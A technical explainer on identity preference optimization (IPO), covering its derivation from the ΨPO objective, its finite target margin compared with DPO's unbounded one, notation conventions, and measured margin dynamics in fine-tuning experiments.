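# Identity preference optimization: training a language model toward a finite preference margin

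## Preference pairs, the reference model and the log-ratio margin

Identity preference optimization (IPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between answers. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training shifts the model's probabilities toward that answer. Azar, Rowland and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced IPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024). They meant it as a correction to direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford University introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The two methods train on the same data and differ only in the loss that training minimizes. DPO's loss keeps falling however far the model separates the better answer from the worse one, while IPO's loss reaches its minimum at a fixed, finite separation. Most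 of the arguments for and against IPO concern that difference.

### Comparisons as training data

A preference pair consists of a prompt, x, and two outputs. A rater has chosen one, the preferred output y_w (w for "win"), over the other, the rejected output y_l. Rafailov and colleagues ran some of their experiments on the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset, which holds 170,000 dialogues between a person and an automated assistant. Each dialogue ends with two candidate replies and a label for the one the human rater preferred. The rater can also be a language model. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of his course on training with human feedback that most recent DPO training uses labels from a strong language model.

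A label of this kind shows which output won but not by how much, and it depends on who did the rating. Azar and colleagues therefore treat each label as a random draw from an underlying probability, p(y beats y'), the share of raters who would choose y over y' for that prompt. We can't tell from one comparison whether 80% of raters would choose the winning output or all of them would.

### The reference model and the KL penalty

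A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability it assigns to a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Fine-tuning changes these probabilities, and the change is measured against the reference model, π_ref, a frozen copy of the model as it stands when preference training begins. Usually this model has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate good example answers. When the outputs in a dataset came from some other model, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune on the preferred outputs alone and use the result as the reference, to bring its distribution closer to the one that produced the data.

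The standard measure of how far the trained model π has moved from the reference model is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over outputs y drawn from π

The divergence is zero when the two models give every output the same probability, and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Suppose the reference model gives two outputs a probability of 0.2 each, and training changes these to 0.3 and 0.1 and leaves the remaining 0.6 as it was. The divergence is then 0.3·ln(1.5) + 0.1·ln(0.5), or about 0.05 nats. The divergence averages the log-ratio over the trained model's own outputs, so an output that the trained model almost never produces contributes little, even if its probability has fallen steeply.

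The KL divergence entered preference training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method DPO set out to simplify. RLHF first fits a reward model, a network that gives each output a numerical score r(y), to a set of preference pairs. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons:

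p(y beats y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two outputs with equal scores have an even chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring output about a 73% chance and a gap of 3 about 95%, and no finite gap gives 100%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities. Giving each output a single score is a substantive assumption about people. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that maximizing such a score presupposes that all outputs fall into a single order, which excludes raters who on the whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

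With the reward model in hand, RLHF trains the language model to maximize

average of r(y) over outputs y drawn from π − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The constant β is the regularization strength, and a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing distance from the reference model. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a language model that produces very different text can receive high scores that don't reflect quality. Without the penalty, the language model may also end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

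Maximizing this objective is laborious. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), has to generate new text throughout training. It also needs a reward network and a value network, and *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) notes that each may be about as large as the language model.

### How DPO removes the reward model

The RLHF objective has an exact solution on paper, which researchers knew before DPO. For a given prompt, the best possible model is

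π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z, or π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for r(y) and put the result back into the objective. It becomes β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, exactly when π = π*.

The optimum is the reference model with each output reweighted by its reward, and a smaller β makes the reweighting sharper. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward output ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1 and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1.

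The formula can't be used directly because Z is a sum over every text the model could write, which would take far too much computation. DPO avoids computing Z by solving the formula for the reward in terms of the model, in three steps.

1. Solve for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β·log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β·log Z. The reward is now a statement about the optimal model.
2. Put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model. Only the difference between two rewards appears there, and β·log Z is the same for both outputs, so it cancels. What remains is p(y_w beats y_l) = σ(β·log[π*(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β·log[π*(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]).
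3. Replace the unknown π* with the model π under training, and choose π so as to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. That means minimizing, on average over the pairs in the dataset, −log σ(β·log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β·log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]).

The last expression is DPO's loss. It has the form of ordinary logistic regression, and training on it requires no separate reward model or text generation. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference model gives every output some probability, any reward function can be written as β·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] after adding a term that depends only on the prompt. This term affects neither the Bradley-Terry probabilities nor the optimal model, so writing the reward this way loses no generality.

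In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, the simpler method performed well. When GPT-4 judged summaries of Reddit posts, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. DPO spread quickly among open models from late 2023. Lambert lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 among the 2025 models that still used it, though he thinks it can produce a solid model but not the best one.

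### The log-ratio margin

Apart from β, everything inside DPO's loss is a single quantity. Regrouping the four probabilities gives the log-ratio margin:

h = log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)]

The first term is the log-odds of the preferred output over the rejected one in the trained model, and the second is the same log-odds in the reference model. The margin is the change in log-odds since training began, in nats. It starts at zero because the trained model starts as a copy of the reference model. DPO's loss on a pair with margin h is −log σ(βh).

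In the earlier example, two outputs each had probability 0.2 under the reference model. If the preferred output is the one that rose to 0.3 and the rejected output is the one that fell to 0.1, the odds of preferred to rejected rose from 1:1 to 3:1, so h = ln 3 − ln 1 ≈ 1.1 nats. The KL divergence for the same change was 0.05 nats, but it averages over everything the model might write, whereas the margin concerns only this pair.

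The margin measures a shift in odds, so it does not determine which output is more likely after training. Suppose the reference model assigns probability 0.01 to the preferred output and 0.09 to the rejected one. If training raises the first to 0.03 and leaves the second unchanged, h is again ln 3, but the rejected output is still three times as probable. The margin also does not determine the two probabilities themselves. If both outputs start at 0.2 and training lowers the preferred one to 0.15 and the rejected one to 0.05, h is also ln 3.

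Real answers are hundreds of tokens long, so their probabilities are very small. Implementations therefore work with log-probabilities summed over tokens. Raising the log-probability of each token in a 110-token preferred output by 0.01 nats adds 1.1 nats to the margin. Each pair needs four sums, two from the trained model and two from the reference model. Since the reference model never changes, implementations can compute its two sums once and store them.

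### A loss without a minimum and a loss with one

DPO's loss on a single pair is log(1 + e^(−βh)). Its slope with respect to h is −β·σ(−βh), which is negative at every finite h. A larger margin therefore always gives a lower loss, which approaches zero as h grows, and no finite margin minimizes it. Tang and colleagues describe the same behavior in logistic regression, where minimizing the loss on perfectly separable data drives the size of the predictions toward infinity.

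Conflicting labels on the same pair give the combined loss a finite minimum, which the loss on one label lacks. If four raters compare the same two outputs, three choose one and the fourth chooses the other, and all four labels are in the dataset, the combined loss is lowest where σ(βh) = 0.75. At β = 0.1, the usual setting of Rafailov and colleagues, that is a margin of about 11 nats. A dataset with only one label per pair records no such disagreement.

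IPO puts the stopping point into the loss itself. Its loss on a pair is

(h − 1/(2τ))²

where τ is IPO's regularization strength and plays the part that β plays in DPO. The loss is zero when the margin equals the target margin, 1/(2τ), a value that Azar and colleagues derive from an objective of their own. On either side of the target it rises. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5 nats, which means multiplying the odds in favor of the preferred output by e^5, or about 148. Doubling τ halves the target to 2.5 nats and cuts that factor to about 12.

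Notation varies between sources. Azar and colleagues multiply the squared term by τ, which doesn't change where the minimum is. Lambert writes β instead of τ. Tang and colleagues write the loss as (βh − 1)², which has its minimum at h = 1/β, so their β corresponds to 2τ.

Comparisons of the two methods often include a third, SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback). Zhao and colleagues combine a hinge loss, max(0, δ − log π(y_w) + log π(y_l)), with a cross-entropy term that keeps the model near its starting point. The original hinge contains no reference model, but Tang and colleagues restate it as max(0, 1 − βh), so all three losses are functions of the same margin. SLiC-HF came out before DPO, as Lambert notes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but it did not catch on.

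| Margin h (nats) | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 | SLiC as restated, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 25 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.64 | 15.2 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 25 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 2,025 | 0 |

The three scales are not comparable, so the table is best read down each column. DPO's loss falls throughout. The hinge loss falls to zero at 10 nats and stays there, so a pair beyond that point no longer affects training. IPO's loss falls to zero at 5 nats and then rises. A margin of 10 nats therefore has the same loss as a margin of zero, and training on that pair would reduce its margin toward 5 nats.

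With DPO, the final margin between the preferred and rejected outputs depends on the other data and on when training stops. IPO's loss sets the same target margin for every pair, whether the rejected output was slightly clumsy or dangerous. The question is whether a fixed margin is a good place to stop, and what a model gains and loses by stopping there.

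## Where the squared loss and its target come from

Azar and colleagues derived the target 1/(2τ) in work first posted in October 2023. They started from an objective that has RLHF and DPO as a special case, changed one function in it, and then looked for a loss on preference pairs with the same optimum as the modified objective. The squared form and the factor of one half both follow from this derivation.

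### One objective for RLHF, DPO and IPO

They call the general objective ΨPO, after the Greek letter psi. For a given prompt, the best model π is the one that maximizes

average of Ψ(p(y beats y')) − τ·KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π and y' drawn from μ

Here μ is the distribution that produced the outputs in the dataset. It may or may not be the reference model. Ψ is any non-decreasing function on [0, 1], and it determines the value assigned to each probability of winning. The opponent y' always comes from μ, which stays fixed during training. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) accordingly describes IPO's aim as optimizing preference probabilities against a fixed policy.

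Let Ψ be the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the probability that y is preferred to y' is σ(r(y) − r(y')), and its log-odds is r(y) − r(y'). Averaging over opponents y' makes the r(y') term a constant, so the objective reduces to the RLHF objective, and DPO has the same optimum. This reduction needs the Bradley-Terry assumption, as the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes. But Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF share an optimum even when no Bradley-Terry model describes the raters, provided that some finite set of rewards fits the data best.

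*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* criticizes log-odds for overvaluing small improvements to outputs that already win almost every time. Raising an output's chance of winning from 50% to 75% adds 1.1 to its log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to about 99.7%, though raters would hardly notice the second change. At 100% the log-odds is infinite, and no finite KL penalty can balance an infinite reward. The paper therefore proposes a Ψ with an upper limit. The simplest candidate is the identity, Ψ(q) = q, which gives IPO its name.

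With the identity, the first term of the objective is the model's average chance of winning. The win rate of an output y, written p(y beats μ), is its chance of beating an opponent drawn at random from μ. IPO's objective is then the RLHF objective with this win rate as the reward, as *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) presents it. This reward always lies between 0 and 1, and it is defined without the Bradley-Terry model, even when the raters' preferences are cyclic.

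Hu and colleagues prove that IPO's optimum approaches the reference model as τ grows and puts all its probability on one output as τ shrinks to zero. They prove a matching result for DPO, but only when every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. IPO doesn't need this condition because its reward is bounded.

### The optimal margin for every pair

The exact solution of the RLHF objective carries over, with the win rate in place of the reward:

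π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(p(y beats μ)/τ)

Divide this expression for one output, y, by the same expression for another, y'. The normalizing constant cancels, as it did in DPO, and taking logarithms gives

h*(y, y') = [p(y beats μ) − p(y' beats μ)]/τ

The left side is the log-ratio margin between the two outputs in the optimal model. If y wins 70% of its comparisons and y' wins 40%, the optimal margin at τ = 0.1 is 0.3/0.1, or 3 nats. Win rates differ by at most 1, so the optimal margin can't exceed 1/τ, which is 10 nats here.

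Where DPO's derivation turns to the Bradley-Terry model, Azar and colleagues treat the formula as a set of equations, one for each pair, and penalize the squared error in each:

average of (h(y, y') − h*(y, y'))², with y and y' drawn independently from μ

This loss is zero at π*. We can't use it yet because h* contains win rates that nobody has measured. Estimating them would take many comparisons for each output, and a typical dataset has only one.

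### Why one label can stand in for two win rates

Proposition 3 of the paper removes the win rates. Let I be 1 if the rater chose y and 0 if the rater chose y'. Then the loss

average of (h(y, y') − I/τ)²

differs from the previous one only by a constant that doesn't depend on the model, so both have the same minimum.

This is surprising because the label has the wrong average for any particular pair. Over many raters, I averages to p(y beats y'), which depends only on these two outputs, whereas h* depends on the difference between their win rates against everything in μ. For example, if two outputs are evenly matched and have equal win rates, the label averages 1/2 but the difference is 0. The discrepancy disappears only in the average over all pairs.

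1. Expand both squares. The term h² is the same in each, and the squared targets don't involve π. The only parts that could differ are the average of h·I and the average of h·[p(y beats μ) − p(y' beats μ)].
2. Split the margin into one part per output: h(y, y') = s(y) − s(y'), where s(y) = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].
3. Take h·I first. In the term s(y)·I, averaging over opponents turns the label into y's win rate. In the term s(y')·I, it turns the label into the chance that y' loses, 1 − p(y' beats μ). Since y and y' come from the same distribution, the two terms combine into the average of s(y)·[2p(y beats μ) − 1].
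4. Now take the other product. Every comparison has one winner, so win rates average 1/2 over μ. Multiplying out and using this fact gives the average of s(y)·[2p(y beats μ) − 1] again.

The argument depends on Ψ being the identity. Labels average to p, but Ψ applied to the labels doesn't average to Ψ(p) unless Ψ's graph is a straight line. If Ψ were the log-odds, it would be infinite for both possible labels.

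Proposition 3 also requires the two outputs in each pair to be independent draws from one distribution. Some datasets don't meet this condition, such as the one Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) used in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* to train a small model with IPO on multiple-choice opinion surveys. The preferred output was the most popular answer in a given country, and the rejected one was a random choice among the rest. One can still minimize the squared loss on such pairs, but Proposition 3 no longer guarantees that the result maximizes the win rate minus the KL penalty.

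Tang and colleagues point to another way to derive the same loss. It starts by fitting a reward model to the labels with a squared loss on the difference between two rewards, instead of RLHF's logistic loss. Without any assumption about the raters, the best-fitting reward is the win rate against μ, up to scale and an added constant. Substituting the log-ratio for that reward, as DPO does, then gives IPO. On this view, IPO differs from DPO in using linear rather than logistic regression.

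### When the optimum is unique

The loss reaches zero at π*, and Theorem 2 shows that it has no other local or global minimum under two conditions. μ and π_ref must give positive probability to the same set of outputs, and the search must cover only models that give positive probability to exactly that set.

The proof represents a model by its logits, one unrestricted number for each output, which become probabilities after exponentiation and normalization. As a function of the logits, the loss is a sum of squared differences plus linear and constant terms, so it is convex and any local minimum is also a global one. The loss is flat only in the direction that adds the same number to every logit. Moving in that direction leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so only one model minimizes the loss. If μ omits some outputs that the reference model can produce, the loss doesn't determine how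 much probability they get, and more than one model minimizes it.

The theorem assumes that the probabilities can vary freely. A language model computes its probabilities from billions of shared weights, and the loss is not convex in those weights, so the theorem identifies the goal of training but does not guarantee that training reaches it.

### Where the half comes from

With targets of I/τ, a win would call for a margin of 1/τ, twice the target that IPO actually uses. The half appears because Azar and colleagues count each recorded comparison in both orders. Read as (y_w, y_l), the pair has label 1 and target 1/τ. Read as (y_l, y_w), it has label 0 and target 0. Swapping the outputs only changes the sign of the margin, which the square removes, so the pair contributes

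½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²)

The last term is a constant and drops out. At τ = 0.1, one order of the pair pulls the margin toward 10 nats and the other toward 0, so the sum of the squared distances is smallest at the midpoint, 5 nats. Counting both orders makes the loss estimate less noisy because it no longer depends on which output came first.

Multiplying the squared loss by τ, as Azar and colleagues do, and expanding the square gives τh² − h plus a constant. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024) uses this form. The −h term rewards a larger margin at a constant rate, while the τh² term penalizes distance from the reference model's odds at a rate that grows with that distance. The two rates are equal at h = 1/(2τ).

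The same paper observes that the penalty, averaged over pairs of outputs from the reference model, measures the variance of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. The original objective instead penalized KL divergence, which is an average of that log-ratio. The two formulations have the same best model, but they can rank other models differently.

### The target for one pair and the optimum over the data

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes IPO as setting the same target margin for every preference pair. That is accurate for the loss on one labeled pair, but the margin that minimizes the loss over a whole dataset is often different, because raters disagree and the same output can appear in several pairs.

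Take two outputs that μ produces equally often, and let the first win with probability p. Half of its opponents are copies of itself, against which its chance is 1/2, so its win rate is (p + 1/2)/2. The second output's win rate is (1 − p + 1/2)/2. Subtracting and dividing by τ gives

h* = (2p − 1)/(2τ)

If every rater chooses the first output (p = 1), the win rates are 3/4 and 1/4, and at τ = 0.1 the optimal margin is 5 nats, equal to the target. If 80% choose it, the win rates are 0.65 and 0.35, and the optimal margin is 3 nats. Averaging the targets over the labels gives the same answer, since 80% of the labels set a target of +5 and 20% set −5, and 0.8·5 − 0.2·5 = 3. The optimum equals the target only when the raters are unanimous. DPO's optimal margin for the same two outputs is log[p/(1 − p)]/β.

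| Raters choosing the first output | IPO optimum in nats, τ = 0.1 | DPO optimum in nats, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 1 | 4.1 |
| 80% | 3 | 13.9 |
| 99% | 4.9 | 46 |
| 100% | 5 | none (grows without limit) |

IPO's target margin rises linearly with the share of raters who prefer an output, so going from 99% to 100% adds 0.1 nats. But when each pair has only one label, the loss on that pair is lowest at a margin of 5 nats in favor of whichever output won. Only similar pairs with the opposite label can bring the margin down toward 3 nats, the target for 80% agreement.

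Margins can also exceed the target. Suppose μ produces three outputs equally often and every rater ranks them A, B, C. Their win rates are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. At τ = 0.1, the optimal margins are 3.3 nats for A over B, 3.3 for B over C and 6.7 for A over C. The three margins can't all equal the target of 5, because the margin of A over C is always the sum of the other two. Minimizing the squared loss therefore leaves two margins below the target and one above it.

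The optimum depends on win rates, so it also depends on which alternatives each output is compared with. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. With uniform sampling, A's win rate is 57% and B's is 63%, because B always beats C. At τ = 0.1, the optimal model therefore raises the log-odds of B over A by 0.67 nats, even though most raters prefer A to B. If C made up only 10% of the samples and A and B made up 45% each, A would have the higher win rate, 55.5% to B's 50.5%.

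Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that this problem is general. For any fixed μ, there are preferences under which IPO doesn't give the highest probability to an output that beats every other, even with a uniform reference model. For any given preferences with such a winner, some μ does put it on top, but finding that μ requires already knowing something about the preferences. When preferences grow stronger the further apart two outputs are in the ranking, as they do under Bradley-Terry, IPO preserves the ranking for every μ, though μ still affects the size of the margins. IPO can do without the Bradley-Terry assumption, but its result is then more sensitive to how the data were collected.

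### The linear case

For one class of models, nobody needs to run gradient descent to find IPO's minimum. In a log-linear model, the logit of an output is a weighted sum of fixed features. Training only the last layer of a language model is an example, with the output of the earlier layers as the features. Ramesh and colleagues show that with a uniform reference model, the margin on a pair is then θ·d, where θ is the vector of weights and d is the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected outputs. The loss becomes (θ·d − 1/(2τ))², summed over pairs. That is ordinary least squares, a linear regression in which every observation has the same value, 1/(2τ). If S is the matrix whose rows are the differences d, and SᵀS is invertible, the solution is

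θ = (1/(2τ))·(SᵀS)⁻¹Sᵀ1

where 1 is a column of ones. Ramesh and colleagues use a weighted version in order to give more influence to groups of raters whom the model serves badly. In this setting τ only rescales the answer. Halving it doubles every weight and every margin and leaves the ranking of the outputs as it was.

### Conflicting conventions for the same loss

Because papers differ in notation, the same value of the constant can mean different targets.

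| Loss on one pair | Target margin | Target at 0.1 | Target at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (h − 1/(2τ))² | 1/(2τ) | 5 nats | 1 nat |
| (βh − 1/2)² | 1/(2β) | 5 nats | 1 nat |
| (βh − 1)² | 1/β | 10 nats | 2 nats |
| (h − β/2)² | β/2 | 0.05 nats | 0.25 nats |

The first form is the most common among these papers. Ramesh and colleagues use it with different symbols, as do Hu and colleagues and *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026). The second form has the same minimum but multiplies the loss by β². At a margin of zero and a constant of 0.1, the slope of the loss is −10 in the first form and −0.1 in the second. The version with τ in front has a slope of −1 at every τ. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales gradients and so cancels most of the effect of such a factor, but the factor matters when someone adds another term to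 the loss.

The third form doubles the target. Tang and colleagues use it, as does *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), which compares IPO with DPO and SLiC at seven values of β. In those experiments, IPO at β = 0.1 has a target of 10 nats, which corresponds to τ = 0.05 in the notation of Azar and colleagues. Chen and colleagues use the fourth form, in which β is 1/τ and a larger β means weaker regularization.

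Using the same value of β doesn't make IPO and DPO comparable either. In the two-output example, when raters are almost evenly split, DPO's optimal margin is about four times IPO's at β = τ, so IPO at τ = 0.1 corresponds roughly to DPO at β = 0.4. The ratio grows without limit as raters approach unanimity, so no single conversion works. Published settings also vary widely within one convention. Hu and colleagues trained IPO at 0.1 on film reviews and at 0.5 on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The target at 0.5 multiplies the odds in favor of the preferred answer by only 2.7, compared with 148 at 0.1.

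## How the margin moves during training: saturation, stopping and reversal

IPO and DPO both start every pair at a margin of zero and begin by raising it. Their gradients differ in how strongly they raise the margin as it grows and in how they affect it once it passes 1/(2τ).

### The slope that multiplies ∇h

By the chain rule, the gradient of a pair's loss is ∇h, the gradient of its margin h, multiplied by the slope of the loss at h. Since the reference model never changes, ∇h = ∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l) whichever loss we use, and only the slope differs. A training step on the pair raises its margin if the slope is negative and lowers it if the slope is positive. If the slope is zero, the pair doesn't change the weights.

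DPO's slope is −βσ(−βh), as before, and IPO's, with the squared loss multiplied by τ, is 2τh − 1.

| Margin h (nats) | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 | SLiC as restated, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | −0.099 | −11 | −0.1 |
| 0 | −0.05 | −1 | −0.1 |
| 5 | −0.038 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 50 | −0.0007 | +9 | 0 |

Only changes within a column are meaningful. DPO's slope at 50 nats is about 1/75 of its starting size but still negative, so the push saturates, fading without changing direction. SLiC's hinge loss pushes at full strength up to 10 nats and then stops. IPO's slope changes linearly and reaches zero at 5 nats, where the push stops. Beyond that point the slope is positive and pulls the margin back, and at 50 nats it is nine times its starting size.

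Early in training these differences are small. Tang and colleagues expand the losses around h = 0 and find that all the smooth losses resemble a squared loss near that point. The squared approximation to DPO has its minimum at 2/β, or 20 nats at β = 0.1, so while the margin is within a few nats of zero, DPO trains much like IPO with a target of 20. At 20 nats the approximation has a slope of zero, but DPO's true slope is still about a quarter of its starting size.

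DPO's push on the margin fades as the table shows, even though the gradient with respect to a rejected output's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) derives this gradient as βσ(−βh)/π(y_l). For β below 1, the denominator shrinks faster than the numerator. But a language model computes logits, and a small change in a logit changes a small probability only in proportion to that probability, which cancels the division by π(y_l).

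### Fading, stopping and holding

Tang and colleagues group losses by their behavior at large margins. With the logistic loss (DPO), the exponential loss and the Savage loss, the slope stays negative but shrinks toward zero, so the margin keeps rising more and more slowly. With the hinge loss, the squared loss (IPO) and the truncated quadratic, max(0, 1 − βh)², the slope reaches zero at a finite margin. Beyond that point, the squared loss pushes the margin back down, while the other two have zero slope, so the pair no longer contributes to the gradient.

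Tang and colleagues illustrated the split with a model that has only three possible outputs, a uniform reference model and one-sided labels. At β = 1, the losses with fading slopes drove the model toward always choosing the top output, while the others kept it closer to the reference model. They conclude that DPO needs a larger β than IPO or SLiC for the same strength of regularization.

Once a pair's margin passes the hinge loss's cutoff, that pair's loss no longer affects the margin. The margin can still grow, because thousands of pairs share the same weights and an update on one pair also moves the margins of others. The pair's own hinge loss does not reverse this growth. Among DPO, SLiC and IPO, only IPO has a loss that pushes a margin back down when it is too large.

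The hinge loss uses less of the data as training goes on. In *RePO*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a hinge loss on log-probabilities per token, without a reference model. Between steps 200 and 400, the share of pairs past the cutoff, which no longer affect the weights, rose from 48% to 58%.

DPO's margins also come to rest in practice, because runs end and small gradients get lost in noise. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, models this with a tolerance, c, below which a pair's slope no longer has any noticeable effect. Setting βσ(−βh) equal to c gives a final margin of

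h = (1/β)·log(β/c − 1)

The slope starts at −β/2, so if β is 2c or less, the pair never moves. Lowering β therefore increases the final margin only until β is near 4.6c, and lowering it further reduces the margin. Kruzhilov found this pattern when training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the preference dataset HelpSteer3 with plain gradient descent. The KL divergence from the reference model reached 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 but only 0.54 at β = 0.01, and at the smallest values of β the model barely moved.

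The tolerance depends on the learning rate, the noise and the length of the run, so the margin at which DPO settles also depends on them, while IPO's loss sets the margin at which IPO settles.

### The path of a single margin

In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) derive formulas for the margin over time. They assume that the model can produce only two outputs, the preferred and the rejected one, and that training takes infinitely small steps. Any probability one output loses then goes to the other, and training moves their logits by equal and opposite amounts. In suitable units of time, the margin's rate of change equals minus the slope of the loss.

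For DPO this gives dh/dt = β/(1 + e^(βh)). Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^(βh) and integrating from a margin of zero gives

e^(βh) + βh = β²t + 1

After a long time, the exponential term dominates and h is approximately (1/β)·log(β²t). The margin has no upper limit, but each doubling of training time adds only (ln 2)/β, or 6.9 nats at β = 0.1.

For IPO, Xu and colleagues use the loss (τh − 1/2)², which gives dh/dt = 2τ²·(1/(2τ) − h). The speed is proportional to the remaining distance, so the margin approaches its target exponentially:

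h(t) = (1/(2τ))·(1 − e^(−2τ²t))

| Time t (arbitrary units) | DPO margin, β = 0.1 | IPO margin, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 270 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 840 | 20 | 5.0 |
| 15,200 | 50 | 5.0 |
| 2.2 million | 100 | 5.0 |

IPO's rate depends on the scale of the loss. It is 2τ² with the scaling used here, 2τ when the squared term is multiplied by τ, and 2 when it has no multiplier.

A real model has far more than two outputs and trains on many pairs at once, so Xu and colleagues replace β with a fitted constant, β_eff, which accounts for the effects of other pairs and of the optimizer. The fitted value was about β/4.4 with 500 training problems and β/1.9 with a full dataset, and they cannot predict it in advance.

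They also show that, for an isolated pair, the Adam optimizer changes only how fast the margin moves. It can't change where the margin stops or make a bounded margin unbounded. Other pairs, however, can push a margin either way and so change where it settles. The theory therefore firmly predicts whether a margin is bounded, but predicts its speed and final value much more loosely.

### Margins in actual training runs

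Xu and colleagues tested the prediction on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, with β = τ = 0.1. They trained it on 500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. By step 2,000, DPO's margin had reached 1,540 nats, while IPO's was oscillating around its target of 5. They repeated the comparison on other datasets and on six other models.

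| Run | DPO margin (nats) | IPO margin (nats, target 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 500 MATH problems | 1,540 | about 5 |
| Qwen3-8B, full MATH (11,600 examples) | 465 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K (school word problems) | 257 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, MBPP (short Python programs) | 160 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME (30 hard exam problems) | 15 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 579 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 367 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 305 | 5.0 |
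| OLMo-2 7B | 629 | 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 204 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 504 | 7.2 |

Outside AIME, DPO's margin was never below 160 nats and IPO's was never above 8.5. Repeated passes over the data can't explain all of the growth in DPO's margin. With four examples per step, the run on 500 problems made about 16 passes, whereas Yan and colleagues describe a single pass as typical. But the full MATH run made only about one pass, and DPO's margin still reached 465 nats.

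The evidence that IPO's margin converges to 5 is weaker. Only three of the eleven IPO runs ended within 1 nat of the target, and six ended at 2 nats or below. The margin of 0.4 on full MATH multiplies the odds in favor of the correct solution by 1.5. A model that had barely trained would also have a small, bounded margin. Xu and colleagues attribute the AIME result to problems that the model could almost never solve. That doesn't explain the full MATH result, because the untrained model already solved 37% of those problems. Training may also have stopped too early, but DPO's margin moved hundreds of nats in the same 3,000 steps.

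A better test of the target is to change it. Xu and colleagues trained with five values of τ for 1,000 steps each.

| τ | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target margin (nats) | 50 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Measured margin (nats) | 45.9 | 26.2 | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.9 |

The measured margin tracks the target as it falls from 50 to 5, but is almost twice the target at τ = 0.2. The average error is 33%. Xu and colleagues attribute the shortfall at τ = 0.01 to the short run and the excess at τ = 0.2 to measurement noise.

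Their repeated runs support the second explanation. Across four random seeds at τ = 0.1, IPO's margin after 1,000 steps ranged from 4.9 to 7.1 nats, so errors of about 2 nats are common. An error that size is small relative to a target of 50 but nearly as large as a target of 2.5. With DPO, the same four seeds gave margins from 152 to 2,219 nats, a spread that Xu and colleagues attribute to the order of the training data.

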